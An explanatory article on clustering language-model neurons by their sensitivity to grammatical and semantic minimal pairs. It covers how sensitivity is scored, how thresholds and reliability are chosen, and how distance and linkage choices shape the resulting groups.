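# Hierarchical clustering of linguistically sensitive neurons in language models

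## What is being clustered, and what would count as a module?

Hierarchical clustering of linguistically sensitive neurons is a way to look for parts inside a language model. A researcher feeds the model many pairs of sentences, usually one grammatical and one ungrammatical, and records how strongly each small internal unit of the model separates the two. Repeating this for dozens of grammatical rules gives every unit a list of scores. A clustering algorithm then groups the units with the most similar lists and merges those groups into larger ones until all the units belong to a single tree, called a dendrogram. One branch might contain units that respond to agreement between subject and verb, and another might contain units that respond to word meaning. Such branches could be modules, but this is hard to establish, partly because the algorithm produces a tree from any table of numbers.

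### Neurons and residual-stream units

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in, so the vector is a running total, known as the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. The MLP expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, then compresses the list back to the original length.

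A neuron is one position in that longer list, and its activation is the number that stands there for a given token. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models for protein sequences, gives the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

output = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Here hᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and vᵢ is a fixed vector, learned in training, that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A researcher disables the neuron by setting hᵢ to zero, which removes that term from the formula.

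The Gemma, Qwen and Llama families use a gated version of the MLP, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) defines as:

MLP(x) = W_down (σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The three W's are learned matrices, σ is the nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. Each neuron now has a gate and a value, and its activation is normally their product, but *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses the gate's output alone. Two studies that both report "neuron activations" may therefore have scored different quantities in the same model.

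The word "neuron" is a larger source of ambiguity. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for a single output dimension of any network component. This definition includes coordinates of the residual stream, which several of the best-known localisation studies use. For example, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, selected units from the outputs of all 32 blocks of LLaMA-3-8B. Each output has 4,096 dimensions, giving 131,072 candidate units. "Residual-stream unit" is a safer name for these, because they differ from MLP neurons in a way that matters for clustering.

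The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons real components of the computation. The residual stream has no such step. In principle, one could rotate all of its axes, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically even though every coordinate means something different. Clusters of these coordinates would therefore be expected to reflect an arbitrary choice of axes. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* finds that the axes are not arbitrary in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

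Residual-stream units match across models somewhat better than arbitrary directions do, but much worse than the best directions. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each unit of one model to the best-correlated unit of another, then rotated the axes at random and matched again. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small gap that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. When they searched for the best possible rotation, it gave much higher correlations than the original axes.

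The case for clustering MLP neurons is stronger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that roughly a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. But a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, since a model may represent more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

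### Minimal pairs

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers need inputs that differ in only one respect. Linguists have long used such inputs, called minimal pairs. "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" differ only in the number marking on the verb, so a unit that reliably responds differently to the two may be involved in agreement.

That example comes from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the benchmark used in most of this work. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, grouped into 12 categories, including agreement, ellipsis and words that only certain contexts permit ("The truck has clearly tipped over" is acceptable, but "The truck has ever tipped over" is not). A program generated the sentences from templates written by linguists, using a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The majority vote of human validators matched the intended judgement in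 96.4% of cases. Warstadt and colleagues call the 67 sets "paradigms" and the 12 categories "phenomena". Studies of individual units tend to call each of the 67 sets a phenomenon, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) do in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, which is more convenient when every set gets its own score.

BLiMP was originally designed to test behaviour. A model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in a pair than to the unacceptable one. *Decoding Probing* (2024) objects that this test looks only at the final output, and uses the same pairs to examine the activations of intermediate layers. Scoring single neurons applies this idea at a finer scale than layers.

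Any clustering built on the benchmark inherits some of its features. The categories are uneven in size. Argument structure has nine sets, determiner-noun agreement has eight, and ellipsis has two. Agreement of some kind accounts for 16 of the 67 sets. Some sets are nearly the same by design, such as one that changes the noun ("that chair", "that chairs") and another that changes the determiner ("that chair", "those chair"). *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that the templates often yield sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings, so a unit may respond to a quirk of the template rather than to the rule. The 12 categories also come from linguistic theory, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out, so a cluster that matches a category matches a hypothesis about grammar, and there is no established account of how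 a model organises these rules to check it against.

*COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) extends the method from grammar to knowledge of the world. "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly" are both well-formed, but only the first is true. The base set contains 49,280 such pairs, covering 3,645 properties and 521 concepts. The concept that lacks the property can be similar to the one that has it (penguin) or very different (table). This choice affects what a score means, because a unit that separates robins from tables may only be responding to the difference between animals and furniture. A second subset tests whether the model carries the property over to an invented word ("A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly"), and a third adds a distracting sentence about another invented creature.

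### A table with two directions

Suppose a researcher has reduced each neuron's behaviour on each phenomenon to one number, its sensitivity. The result is a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every phenomenon. With BLiMP alone, 67,000 sentence pairs shrink to 67 numbers per neuron, and that row of numbers is the neuron's sensitivity profile. An invented miniature looks like this:

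| | Subject-verb agreement | Determiner-noun agreement | "Ever" and "any" | Properties of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Neuron B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Neuron C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Neuron D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Clustering the rows is meant to identify the kinds of neuron the model has. Here it groups A and B, the two agreement neurons, and leaves C, a specialist of another sort, and D, a generalist, on their own. To find which phenomena rely on the same neurons, we cluster the columns instead. This groups the two kinds of agreement, because they score high on the same neurons.

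In this small example, the row clusters and column clusters match, but they don't have to. If a thousand neurons all respond equally to both kinds of agreement, but with strengths that vary smoothly from very weak to very strong, the two agreement columns are identical and merge at once, while the rows form a continuum with no groups. The rows can also form groups when the columns don't. Suppose there are three phenomena and three equally large groups of neurons, where one group responds to the first and second phenomena, another to the second and third, and the last to the first and third. The rows fall into three clear groups, but every pair of columns is equally far apart, so no grouping of the phenomena is better than any other.

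Far more studies have compared columns than have clustered rows. Kryvosheieva and colleagues identified the 1% of residual-stream units most responsive to each BLiMP phenomenon and measured the overlap for all 2,211 pairs of phenomena. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* compares phenomena by the activation differences that their minimal pairs produce in more than 100 models. Both studies are informative about the mechanisms that phenomena share, but neither can establish that neurons fall into distinct types.

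The clearest example of the row direction is *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper that applies the whole procedure to Qwen3. For each pair from BLiMP and COMPS, the method records every neuron's activation at the last token of both the acceptable and the unacceptable sentence. A correlation-based score then measures how reliably each neuron separates the two. Averaging the scores within each layer gives a curve over the model's depth, and its peaks mark the layers where a distinction is strongest. The final step is hierarchical clustering of only the most sensitive neurons from those peak layers. The paper reports both general-purpose and specialised groups among them.

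The procedure trains no auxiliary classifier, so there is no risk that a classifier, rather than the model, has learned the distinction. But it selects neurons twice before clustering them, first by layer and then by sensitivity. The tree therefore describes a small and unusual part of the model, and neurons that the selection left out might have filled any gap between two groups.

### Three things "modular" can mean

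*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) compares modularity to beauty in art: everyone thinks it is important, but nobody can define it exactly. When applied to neurons in a language model, the word can refer to at least three different claims.

In the weakest sense, a module is functional, a group of neurons that respond alike. Its members must resemble each other and also differ from other neurons by more than they would if responses varied smoothly. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) treats modularity as a matter of degree and reserves "modular" for systems whose specialisation is very pronounced. If response profiles vary continuously, a clustering algorithm will still divide them into groups, but the boundaries will reflect the algorithm's settings.

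A stronger, causal claim concerns what happens when someone disables the group. AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced the 0.125% of a model's units whose responses to sentences most exceeded their responses to strings of non-words, and performance on three language benchmarks fell markedly. Silencing the same number of random units had little effect. This shows that the chosen units matter. The usual standard for separate modules is stricter and comes from the study of brain injuries, where it is called a double dissociation. Disabling one group must harm one ability and spare another, and disabling a second group must do the reverse. Without the second result, the first ability might simply be the more fragile of the two.

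Researchers often use similar responses as a substitute for this test, but Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe a case where this fails. They trained small recurrent networks on a set of cognitive tasks and compared two tasks with nothing in common. In networks with one type of activation function, 74% of units specialised in one task or the other, and disabling each set of units produced a clear double dissociation, with a score of 0.59. In networks with another type, 30% of units still looked specialised, but the dissociation score was 0.00 because disabling the units for one task did too much damage to the other. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but if anything that strengthens the warning, since their tasks were distinct by construction.

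*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) describes structural modules as sub-networks with dense connections inside and sparse connections between them, and a survey, *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), cites image classifiers whose weights show some clustering of this kind. This definition needs adapting for transformers, because neurons in the same MLP have no direct connections to each other and influence later neurons only through the residual stream. A structural test would have to measure how strongly the vector that one neuron writes to the stream drives the later neurons that read from it. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* finds that only extreme structural separation led to separate functions, so function can't be confidently inferred from structure.

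A dendrogram of sensitivity profiles contains no information about weights or the effects of interventions. Two neurons can be adjacent in it even if one affects the model's output and the other has no detectable effect. The dendrogram is therefore evidence about the functional claim only, and that evidence is incomplete because the algorithm joins all the neurons into a tree whether or not they form separate groups.

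How much this limits the method depends on its purpose. Responses alone are somewhat useful for comparing models with the brain, since neuroscientists also find the human language network by contrasting activity on sentences and non-words. Saha and colleagues note that extensive study of that network has found no reliable separation of grammar from meaning at the level of single voxels, the small volumes that a brain scanner resolves, so a model with distinct clusters for the two would make an interesting contrast. Targeted editing, in which an engineer repairs one ability without disturbing others, requires groups with separable effects, which a tidy clustering tree does not guarantee. The most ambitious goal is to understand a model by describing a few dozen groups instead of a hundred thousand units. The units in each group would then have to respond alike, and the groups would have to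 work somewhat independently, or the description of one group would keep changing with the state of the others.

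## How is a neuron's sensitivity to a linguistic phenomenon measured?

For a BLiMP set, each entry in the table of neurons and phenomena summarizes a neuron's 1,000 activations on acceptable sentences and 1,000 on unacceptable ones. The simplest summary is the difference between the two averages, but a difference of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the neuron's activation varies from sentence to sentence. Most scores therefore compare the difference with that variation, though they differ in which variation they include.

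### Scores built on activation differences

Kryvosheieva and colleagues use Welch's t-statistic, a standard measure of how clearly two sets of numbers differ. They record a unit's activation at the last token of every sentence, drop the sign, and compute:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average magnitudes on acceptable and unacceptable sentences, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n is the number of sentences in each group. The units with the highest t count as responsive to the phenomenon. Taken literally, this rule excludes a unit with reliably larger magnitudes on unacceptable sentences, because its t is large and negative, even though it separates the two groups just as well.

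Welch's test also treats the two groups of sentences as independent samples, although the sentences come in pairs. Suppose a neuron averages 1.0 on acceptable sentences and 0.9 on unacceptable ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups because it also responds to vocabulary. With 1,000 pairs, Welch's t is about 2.2. But the two sentences in a pair share most of their words, so their activations may be correlated, say at 0.95. A paired test uses only the difference within each pair, where the effect of vocabulary largely cancels, and gives a t of 10.

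The published abstract of *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* describes a correlation-based metric computed from paired activation vectors, but does not state the formula. At least two formulas fit that description, and they can give completely different results. For example, a neuron might have activations of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 on three acceptable sentences, and 1, 2 and 3 on their unacceptable partners.

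One option is to correlate the activations with the labels, coding acceptable as 1 and unacceptable as 0, which gives 0.29. This correlation is a rescaled Welch's t, r = t / √(t² + 2n − 2), so the two scores would rank neurons identically if they used the same activations. The other option is to correlate the acceptable list with the unacceptable list and treat a low correlation as a sign of separation. Here the two lists are perfectly correlated, so the neuron gets the worst possible score even though its activation is higher on the acceptable sentence in every pair. A neuron that produced random noise would score much better. The abstract describes the score as a measure of how reliably a neuron distinguishes the two sentences, which fits the first option better, but the Qwen3 clusters are hard to interpret without knowing for certain which option was used.

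All of these methods score neurons one at a time, so they miss distinctions spread thinly across many neurons. *Decoding Probing* trains a classifier on a whole layer, which can combine hundreds of weak signals. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* also analyzes the activation pattern as a whole. Clustering the rows requires a profile for each neuron, which neither approach provides.

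### From sensitivity to selectivity

A neuron that is sensitive to subject-verb agreement may respond equally to every other kind of error. One score that can tell the two cases apart is the syntactic sensitivity index (SSI), which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2025. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who call it the syntactic selectivity index, describe it as expressing how strongly a unit's activation magnitude separates the sentences of one phenomenon relative to the others. A simple version of the idea, though not necessarily the index's exact formula, is:

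selectivity to p = sensitivity to p − average sensitivity to the other phenomena

In the invented table from the previous section, neuron A scored 0.8 on subject-verb agreement and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.0 on the other three phenomena, so its selectivity for subject-verb agreement is about 0.53. Neuron D scored 0.6 on all four, so its selectivity for each is zero, the same as that of a neuron that responds to nothing. A researcher who clusters selectivity scores may therefore miss neurons like D that respond to every phenomenon.

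Selectivity also depends on which other phenomena are in the table. If the table contained only the two agreement columns, neuron A's selectivity to subject-verb agreement would fall from 0.53 to 0.1, even though the neuron had not changed. A neuron that responds to all of BLiMP's agreement sets looks less selective than an equally specialized neuron whose rule has only one set, because its response to each agreement set is compared partly with its responses to the others.

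To identify neurons that respond to particular languages, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a neuron's activation patterns overlap for each pair of languages, instead of using averages. It then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between languages in different groups is as small as possible, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. The same procedure could work for grammatical phenomena, and it would allow a neuron to be assigned to several phenomena at once. However, it assumes that the neuron specializes in the smaller group, and a neuron that responds to most phenomena and ignores a few would violate that assumption.

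### Attribution patching

Activation differences measure what a neuron responds to, whether or not the response has any influence on the model's output. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a method that takes the output into account, called attribution patching. Their pairs are prompts that call for different continuations. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Both prompts are good English, so the contrast is between two correct answers rather than between a correct sentence and an error. For each MLP neuron i, the score is:

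attributionᵢ = (zᵢ original − zᵢ alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

The z's are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, at the last token before the answer. L is the model's preference for the right answer, measured as the raw score (logit) for "are" minus the one for "is". The last term is a gradient, the rate at which L changes with a very small change in the neuron's activation. The product estimates how much replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the other prompt would reduce the preference for "are". Doing that replacement separately for every neuron would be very slow, whereas the gradient gives estimates for all of them at once. Han and colleagues add up the scores over the task's examples that the model answers correctly in both versions.

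Two invented neurons show how far this can depart from a plain activation difference:

| | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Difference | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron E | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Neuron F | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

E is about eight times as sensitive as F when measured by activation difference, but F is almost ten times as important as E when measured by attribution. E's activation clearly differs between singular and plural subjects, but changing it would barely alter the choice between "are" and "is". Perhaps the model uses E for something else, such as choosing "they" over "it" in the next sentence. F's activation differs only slightly, but the choice of verb is very sensitive to it. A tree built from activation differences would put E among the number detectors, while one built from attributions would put it among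 the neurons with no role in agreement.

The two kinds of score also use different contrasts. For example, a neuron might be active whenever the verb is plural. "Annoy" is correct after "the cats" and wrong after "the cat", so if a set contains equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, this neuron is active equally often on acceptable and unacceptable sentences, and its t-statistic will be near zero. Attribution patching can still find it, because the activation difference and the gradient both change sign when the right answer is singular instead of plural, so their product stays positive. Acceptability scores therefore favour neurons that respond to errors, while attribution favours neurons that help to choose the right form, and these could be different neurons.

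Attribution is an approximation, because the gradient describes the effect of very small changes in activation and the replacement may change the activation a lot. Han and colleagues cite its strong results on a benchmark of interpretability methods as evidence that it closely approximates interventions that require more compute. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post based on about 20 hours of work with Gemma-2-2B, found that attribution was good for choosing candidate neurons but overestimated the effects of larger changes. Attribution can also underestimate effects, since a neuron with a gradient near zero may still have an effect when its activation changes a lot.

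### Choices that change the profile

After a researcher picks a formula, several smaller decisions can still change a neuron's profile and therefore its place in the tree.

The measured sensitivity also depends on whether the signs of the activations are kept. If a unit's activation is around 0.8 on acceptable sentences and around −0.8 on unacceptable ones, it separates them perfectly. But if we take absolute values first, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues do, the two groups look the same and t is about zero. Negative values seem to matter for grammar in particular. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) studies the values that enter a neuron's nonlinear function, and reports that one subpopulation of neurons uses the negative ones specifically for syntax.

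The score can also be negative. Han and colleagues keep only neurons with positive attributions, which support the right answer. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) argues that task performance also depends on inhibitory neurons and how they interact with the supportive ones. A neuron that supports agreement and one that works against it have opposite profiles under signed scores, but absolute scores make them look identical, so a clustering algorithm will merge them.

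Researchers must also choose where in the sentence to read the activation. The usual choice is the last token, which is convenient because it comes after everything else and gives one number per sentence. BLiMP sentences end in a punctuation mark, so unless the researcher strips it, the last token is a full stop or a question mark. An MLP neuron at that position can respond to an earlier error only if attention has carried information about it forward. A neuron that responds strongly but only at the verb would score zero with this method. Averaging over all tokens would catch this neuron but dilute its response with many irrelevant tokens. Reading the activation at the critical word avoids the dilution, but that word often differs between the two sentences, so a neuron may simply respond to one word more than the other.

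Scores for different phenomena may also need rescaling before they are comparable. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of sentences. The base set of COMPS has about 49 times as many pairs as a BLiMP set, so an effect of the same size gives a t about seven times as large on COMPS. Without a correction, world knowledge, which COMPS tests, would dominate every profile. A common correction is to subtract each phenomenon's mean score and divide by its standard deviation, but this can make a neuron that is equally sensitive to two phenomena look like a specialist in one. For example, if a neuron scores 5 on both phenomena, and the average neuron scores 5 on the first and 2 on the second with a standard deviation of 1 on each, the neuron's rescaled scores are 0 and 3. Both the raw and the rescaled scores are reasonable descriptions of the neuron, but they lead to different clusters.

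The choice of layers also matters. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* takes its neurons from peak layers, which come early in Qwen3 for syntax and morphology. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and MLP modules in seven other models. They found that the units responsive to subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers, while those for ellipsis and several other phenomena were in the first layers, with few in the middle. The two studies used different methods as well as different models, and averaging over a layer can hide a small number of very sensitive neurons that a ranking of individual units would find. If agreement neurons were also concentrated in the final layers of Qwen3, a clustering restricted to early peaks would leave out most of them.

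Because the residual stream is a running total, a coordinate that scores high after one layer will often score high after the next. A search over all layers counts these as separate units, so a cluster of residual-stream units may consist largely of the same coordinate repeated.

### How sensitive is sensitive enough?

Most studies keep only the highest-scoring neurons, and the cutoff varies widely. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeat their top-1% analysis at 0.5% and 5%. Han and colleagues use 0.1%, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

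Han and colleagues also tested what the cutoff does. They selected neurons for 46 tasks in four domains, one of which was language, and compared the sets using the Jaccard index: the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They did this at four thresholds:

| Neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
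| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The within-domain overlap is significantly higher at every threshold, but the size of the difference depends on the threshold. At 0.05% the domains look sharply separate, and at 5% they look like slight variations on a common pool. Han and colleagues attribute this to specialisation being concentrated in the top-ranked neurons, and note that larger sets also overlap more by chance. Chance can't be the main explanation, though, since two random 5% sets would have a Jaccard index of only about 2.6%. Most of the 10.2% must reflect neurons that tasks in different domains share, at least as measured by attribution patching. A strict threshold leaves these shared neurons out, which makes the model look more modular.

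With a loose threshold, the selected units can be only slightly more important than units picked at random. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues disabled the top 0.5% of units for a phenomenon, accuracy fell by 5.34 points, compared with 0.97 for random units. When they disabled the top 5%, it fell by 15.17 points, compared with 12.72 for random units.

A percentage cutoff also selects some neurons as "sensitive" to every phenomenon, even one the model has never learned. To guard against this, Han and colleagues require the model to answer both versions correctly on at least 60% of a task's pairs, where chance is 25%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues select units for all 67 BLiMP sets.

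The alternative is to set a fixed threshold on effect size, which allows the count to be zero. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) does this for neurons that separate different senses of the same word, using a sense selectivity index that it also abbreviates to SSI. It requires a score above 2, which it describes as the conventional mark of a large effect, although the usual convention for the measure it refers to, Cohen's d, is 0.8. Fewer than 1% of MLP neurons passed at any layer of the 12-layer models. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 roughly doubled the number, so the exact count is somewhat arbitrary. At every threshold the study used, word senses could be decoded from the selective neurons with over 90% accuracy, but from the insensitive ones only at around chance.

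### Would new sentences give the same scores?

All these scores come from a sample of sentences. If a different sample gave very different scores, any clusters built on them would be artifacts of the sample. The best evidence on how stable the scores are comes from Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who split each BLiMP set into two halves of 500 pairs and selected the top 1% of units separately with each half. On average over seven models, the two selections shared between 62.99% and 95.45% of their units, depending on the phenomenon.

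If the two halves' selections were random, they would share about 1% of their units. The paper gives this baseline as 0.01% of all units, which is equivalent because each selection contains 1% of all units. Mistral-7B, for example, has 131,072 residual-stream units, so each selection contains 1,310. Random selections would share about 13 units, while overlaps of 63% and 95% would mean roughly 825 and 1,250 shared units.

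High overlap could also arise because some units have unusually large or variable activations and might be selected in any comparison. To check, the researchers took only the acceptable sentences from each set, relabelled half of them as unacceptable, and ran the selection again on two halves of this fake contrast. The overlap was 1.03%, almost exactly chance, so units that stand out regardless of the labels can't explain the original result.

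The control doesn't rule out effects of BLiMP's templates, although Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that it does. It contains no unacceptable sentences, so it can't detect a superficial cue that distinguishes them from acceptable ones, such as a rare sequence of words. Both halves of a set come from the same template, so a unit that responded to such a cue would be selected in both. Testing on other materials is more informative. The units selected with BLiMP overlapped more than expected by chance with those selected using three other benchmarks (p = 0.03), though only for subject-verb agreement and, in one benchmark, dependencies between a question word and its gap.

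Another control replaced a noun or verb in an acceptable sentence with a word of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar. Of the units selected for this contrast, 13.33% were also selected for agreement. This overlap is low compared with the split-half figures but well above the 1% expected by chance, so some "agreement" units probably respond to wording changes more generally.

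A reliable measurement requires enough sentences. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found slightly lower consistency with 200 pairs per sample than with 500. One of the other benchmarks had only 40 pairs, and the units selected from its two halves overlapped less than those selected from the whole benchmark and from BLiMP. Consistency also varied by language. In Gemma, the average split-half overlap was 82.52% for English, 81.60% for Chinese and 65.97% for Russian. Consistency does not imply that the selected units are important, since across the 67 phenomena it had no significant relationship with the damage caused by disabling them.

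This evidence is encouraging for clustering neurons, but indirect. It concerns residual-stream units and shows only that membership of the top 1% is stable. Clustering uses a neuron's scores on all the phenomena, including its middling scores, which could be much noisier.

Noise damages clusters in two ways. First, it hides real similarity. If reliability is the share of the variation in a neuron's scores that would recur with new sentences, and the errors are independent, then:

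observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of neuron 1 × reliability of neuron 2)

If two neurons had identical true profiles, each measured with a reliability of 0.5, noise would reduce their observed correlation to about 0.5. Noise also makes unrelated neurons look similar. A thousand neurons form about 500,000 pairs, and if all their profiles were random numbers over 67 phenomena, a handful of pairs would still correlate above 0.5. The algorithm cannot distinguish these pairs from neurons with identical true profiles, so it joins both kinds at about the same height in the tree.

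The errors may not be independent either, because researchers score all the neurons on the same sentences. An odd batch of sentences can push many neurons' scores in the same direction and produce a cluster that looks convincing. Scoring the neurons on separate halves of the sentences would help with this, but collecting more neurons would not. A neuron's 67 scores from one half should correlate strongly with its 67 scores from the other, and two neurons that belong together should still resemble each other when each is scored on a different half.

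## How do the distance measure, the linkage method and the cut decide the groups?

Once every neuron has a sensitivity profile, a researcher must choose how to measure the distance between two neurons and between two groups, and where to cut the tree. The groups depend heavily on these choices. In one example below, two standard linkage methods group the same five neurons in ways that agree with each other less than random groupings would.

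### Building the tree

The usual method, called agglomerative clustering, starts with every neuron in a group of its own. *Distributed Lance-William Clustering Algorithm* (2017) describes the rest as a loop:

1. Find the two groups with the smallest distance between them.
2. Merge them. The distance between them becomes the height of the join in the dendrogram.
3. Recalculate the distance from the merged group to every other group.
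4. Return to step 1 until one group remains.

Clustering n neurons takes n − 1 merges. The program never reverses a merge, so a bad early merge affects everything above it in the tree.

The common linkage methods differ only in step 3. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) credits Lance and Williams with first bringing them under a single formula, in 1966 and 1967:

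d(k, i∪j) = αᵢ d(k, i) + αⱼ d(k, j) + β d(i, j) + γ |d(k, i) − d(k, j)|

Here i and j are the two groups that have just merged, k is any other group, and the linkage method determines the four coefficients. *Hierarchical clustering with OWA-based linkages, the Lance-Williams formula, and dendrogram inversions* (2023) points out that the formula uses only the three distances among these groups and the groups' sizes. Once the program has the initial distances, it no longer needs the profiles.

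The drawback is memory, because the program has to hold a distance for every pair of neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100,000 neurons need about 5 billion distances, or 40 GB at 8 bytes each. Llama-3.1-8B has about 458,000 MLP neurons, which would need roughly 840 GB. This is one reason to select neurons before clustering them. The largest set of top neurons that Han and colleagues selected for a task had 2,523 members, and their distances take up about 25 MB.

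That isn't a very strong reason, though, because some programs store the data and calculate distances as needed, instead of storing the distances (*Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, 2011). With 67 scores per neuron, 100,000 profiles take up only 54 MB. For Ward's linkage, *ParChain* (2021) reduces the storage further, to one mean and one variance per group.

The running time is also manageable. Searching the whole table before every merge takes a number of steps proportional to n³, but the nearest-neighbour chain method reduces this to n². It moves from a group to its nearest neighbour, then to that group's nearest neighbour, and so on until it finds two groups that are each other's nearest neighbours, which it merges. For 100,000 neurons, n² is ten billion, which an ordinary server can easily handle. The size of the table is therefore not a good enough reason for a study to cluster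 only the most sensitive neurons.

### Distances between neurons

Consider four new invented neurons, with scores on two kinds of agreement and two kinds of word meaning:

| | Agreement 1 | Agreement 2 | Meaning 1 | Meaning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neuron B | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Neuron C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Neuron D | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.2 |

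A and B both respond mainly to agreement, but B's scores are a quarter of A's. C and D both respond mainly to meaning, and D's scores are a quarter of C's. Four common measures give very different distances between them:

| Pair | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation | Absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same preference, different strength) | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D (different preference, both weak) | 0.38 | 0.77 | 1.99 | 0.009 |
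| A and C (different preference, both strong) | 1.50 | 0.77 | 1.99 | 0.009 |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between scores. B and D are the closest pair on this measure, so the algorithm merges them first, although they have only their weak scores in common. A and C are then equally far from the merged pair, and farther from each other. The program joins whichever of them it takes first to B and D, so a cut into two groups leaves the other on its own and doesn't separate agreement from meaning in either case.

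Cosine distance compares the proportions of two profiles and ignores their overall strength:

cosine distance = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

In this formula, x · y is the sum of the products of matching scores, and ‖x‖ is the length of profile x, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Correlation distance, 1 − r, applies the same formula after subtracting each neuron's mean score from its scores. Both measures give a distance of zero between A and B and between C and D.

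Correlation distance subtracts each neuron's mean score, so it can place a generalist very close to a specialist. A neuron with scores of 0.61, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.60 responds almost equally to everything, but its correlation distance from A is only 0.004 because its tiny differences follow the same pattern as A's large ones. Its cosine distances from A and C are 0.21 and 0.22, which place it between the two. If all four scores were equal, the correlation would be undefined. Correlation is therefore a poor choice for testing whether a model has generalists as well as specialists.

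Cosine and correlation distances ignore strength, so they weight weak and strong neurons equally, even though noise makes up a larger share of a weak neuron's scores. With these distances, dropping insensitive neurons before clustering makes sense even when memory isn't a constraint.

Absolute correlation distance, 1 − |r|, gives two neurons a distance of zero if their profiles are identical or exactly opposite in shape. This can suit models with gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation is usually the product of a gate and a value. Flipping the sign of every weight that produces the value, and of every weight that carries the neuron's output to the residual stream, would flip the activation's sign without changing the model's behavior. The sign is therefore arbitrary. Consistent with this, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that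 the product was positive almost exactly half the time in every layer of both models it examined. If the scores keep the sign of the activation difference, two neurons with the same role can have opposite profiles, and absolute correlation correctly puts them together.

By contrast, the scores of A and C are all positive, and their correlation is −0.99 only because subtracting the mean turns low scores into negative ones. Absolute correlation puts them 0.009 apart, so clustering would merge an agreement neuron with a meaning neuron almost immediately. A distance of 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine avoids both problems, because it is 0 between a neuron and its mirror image and 0.77 between A and C. Attribution scores don't need the absolute value, because flipping the sign of an activation also flips the sign of its gradient, which leaves their product unchanged.

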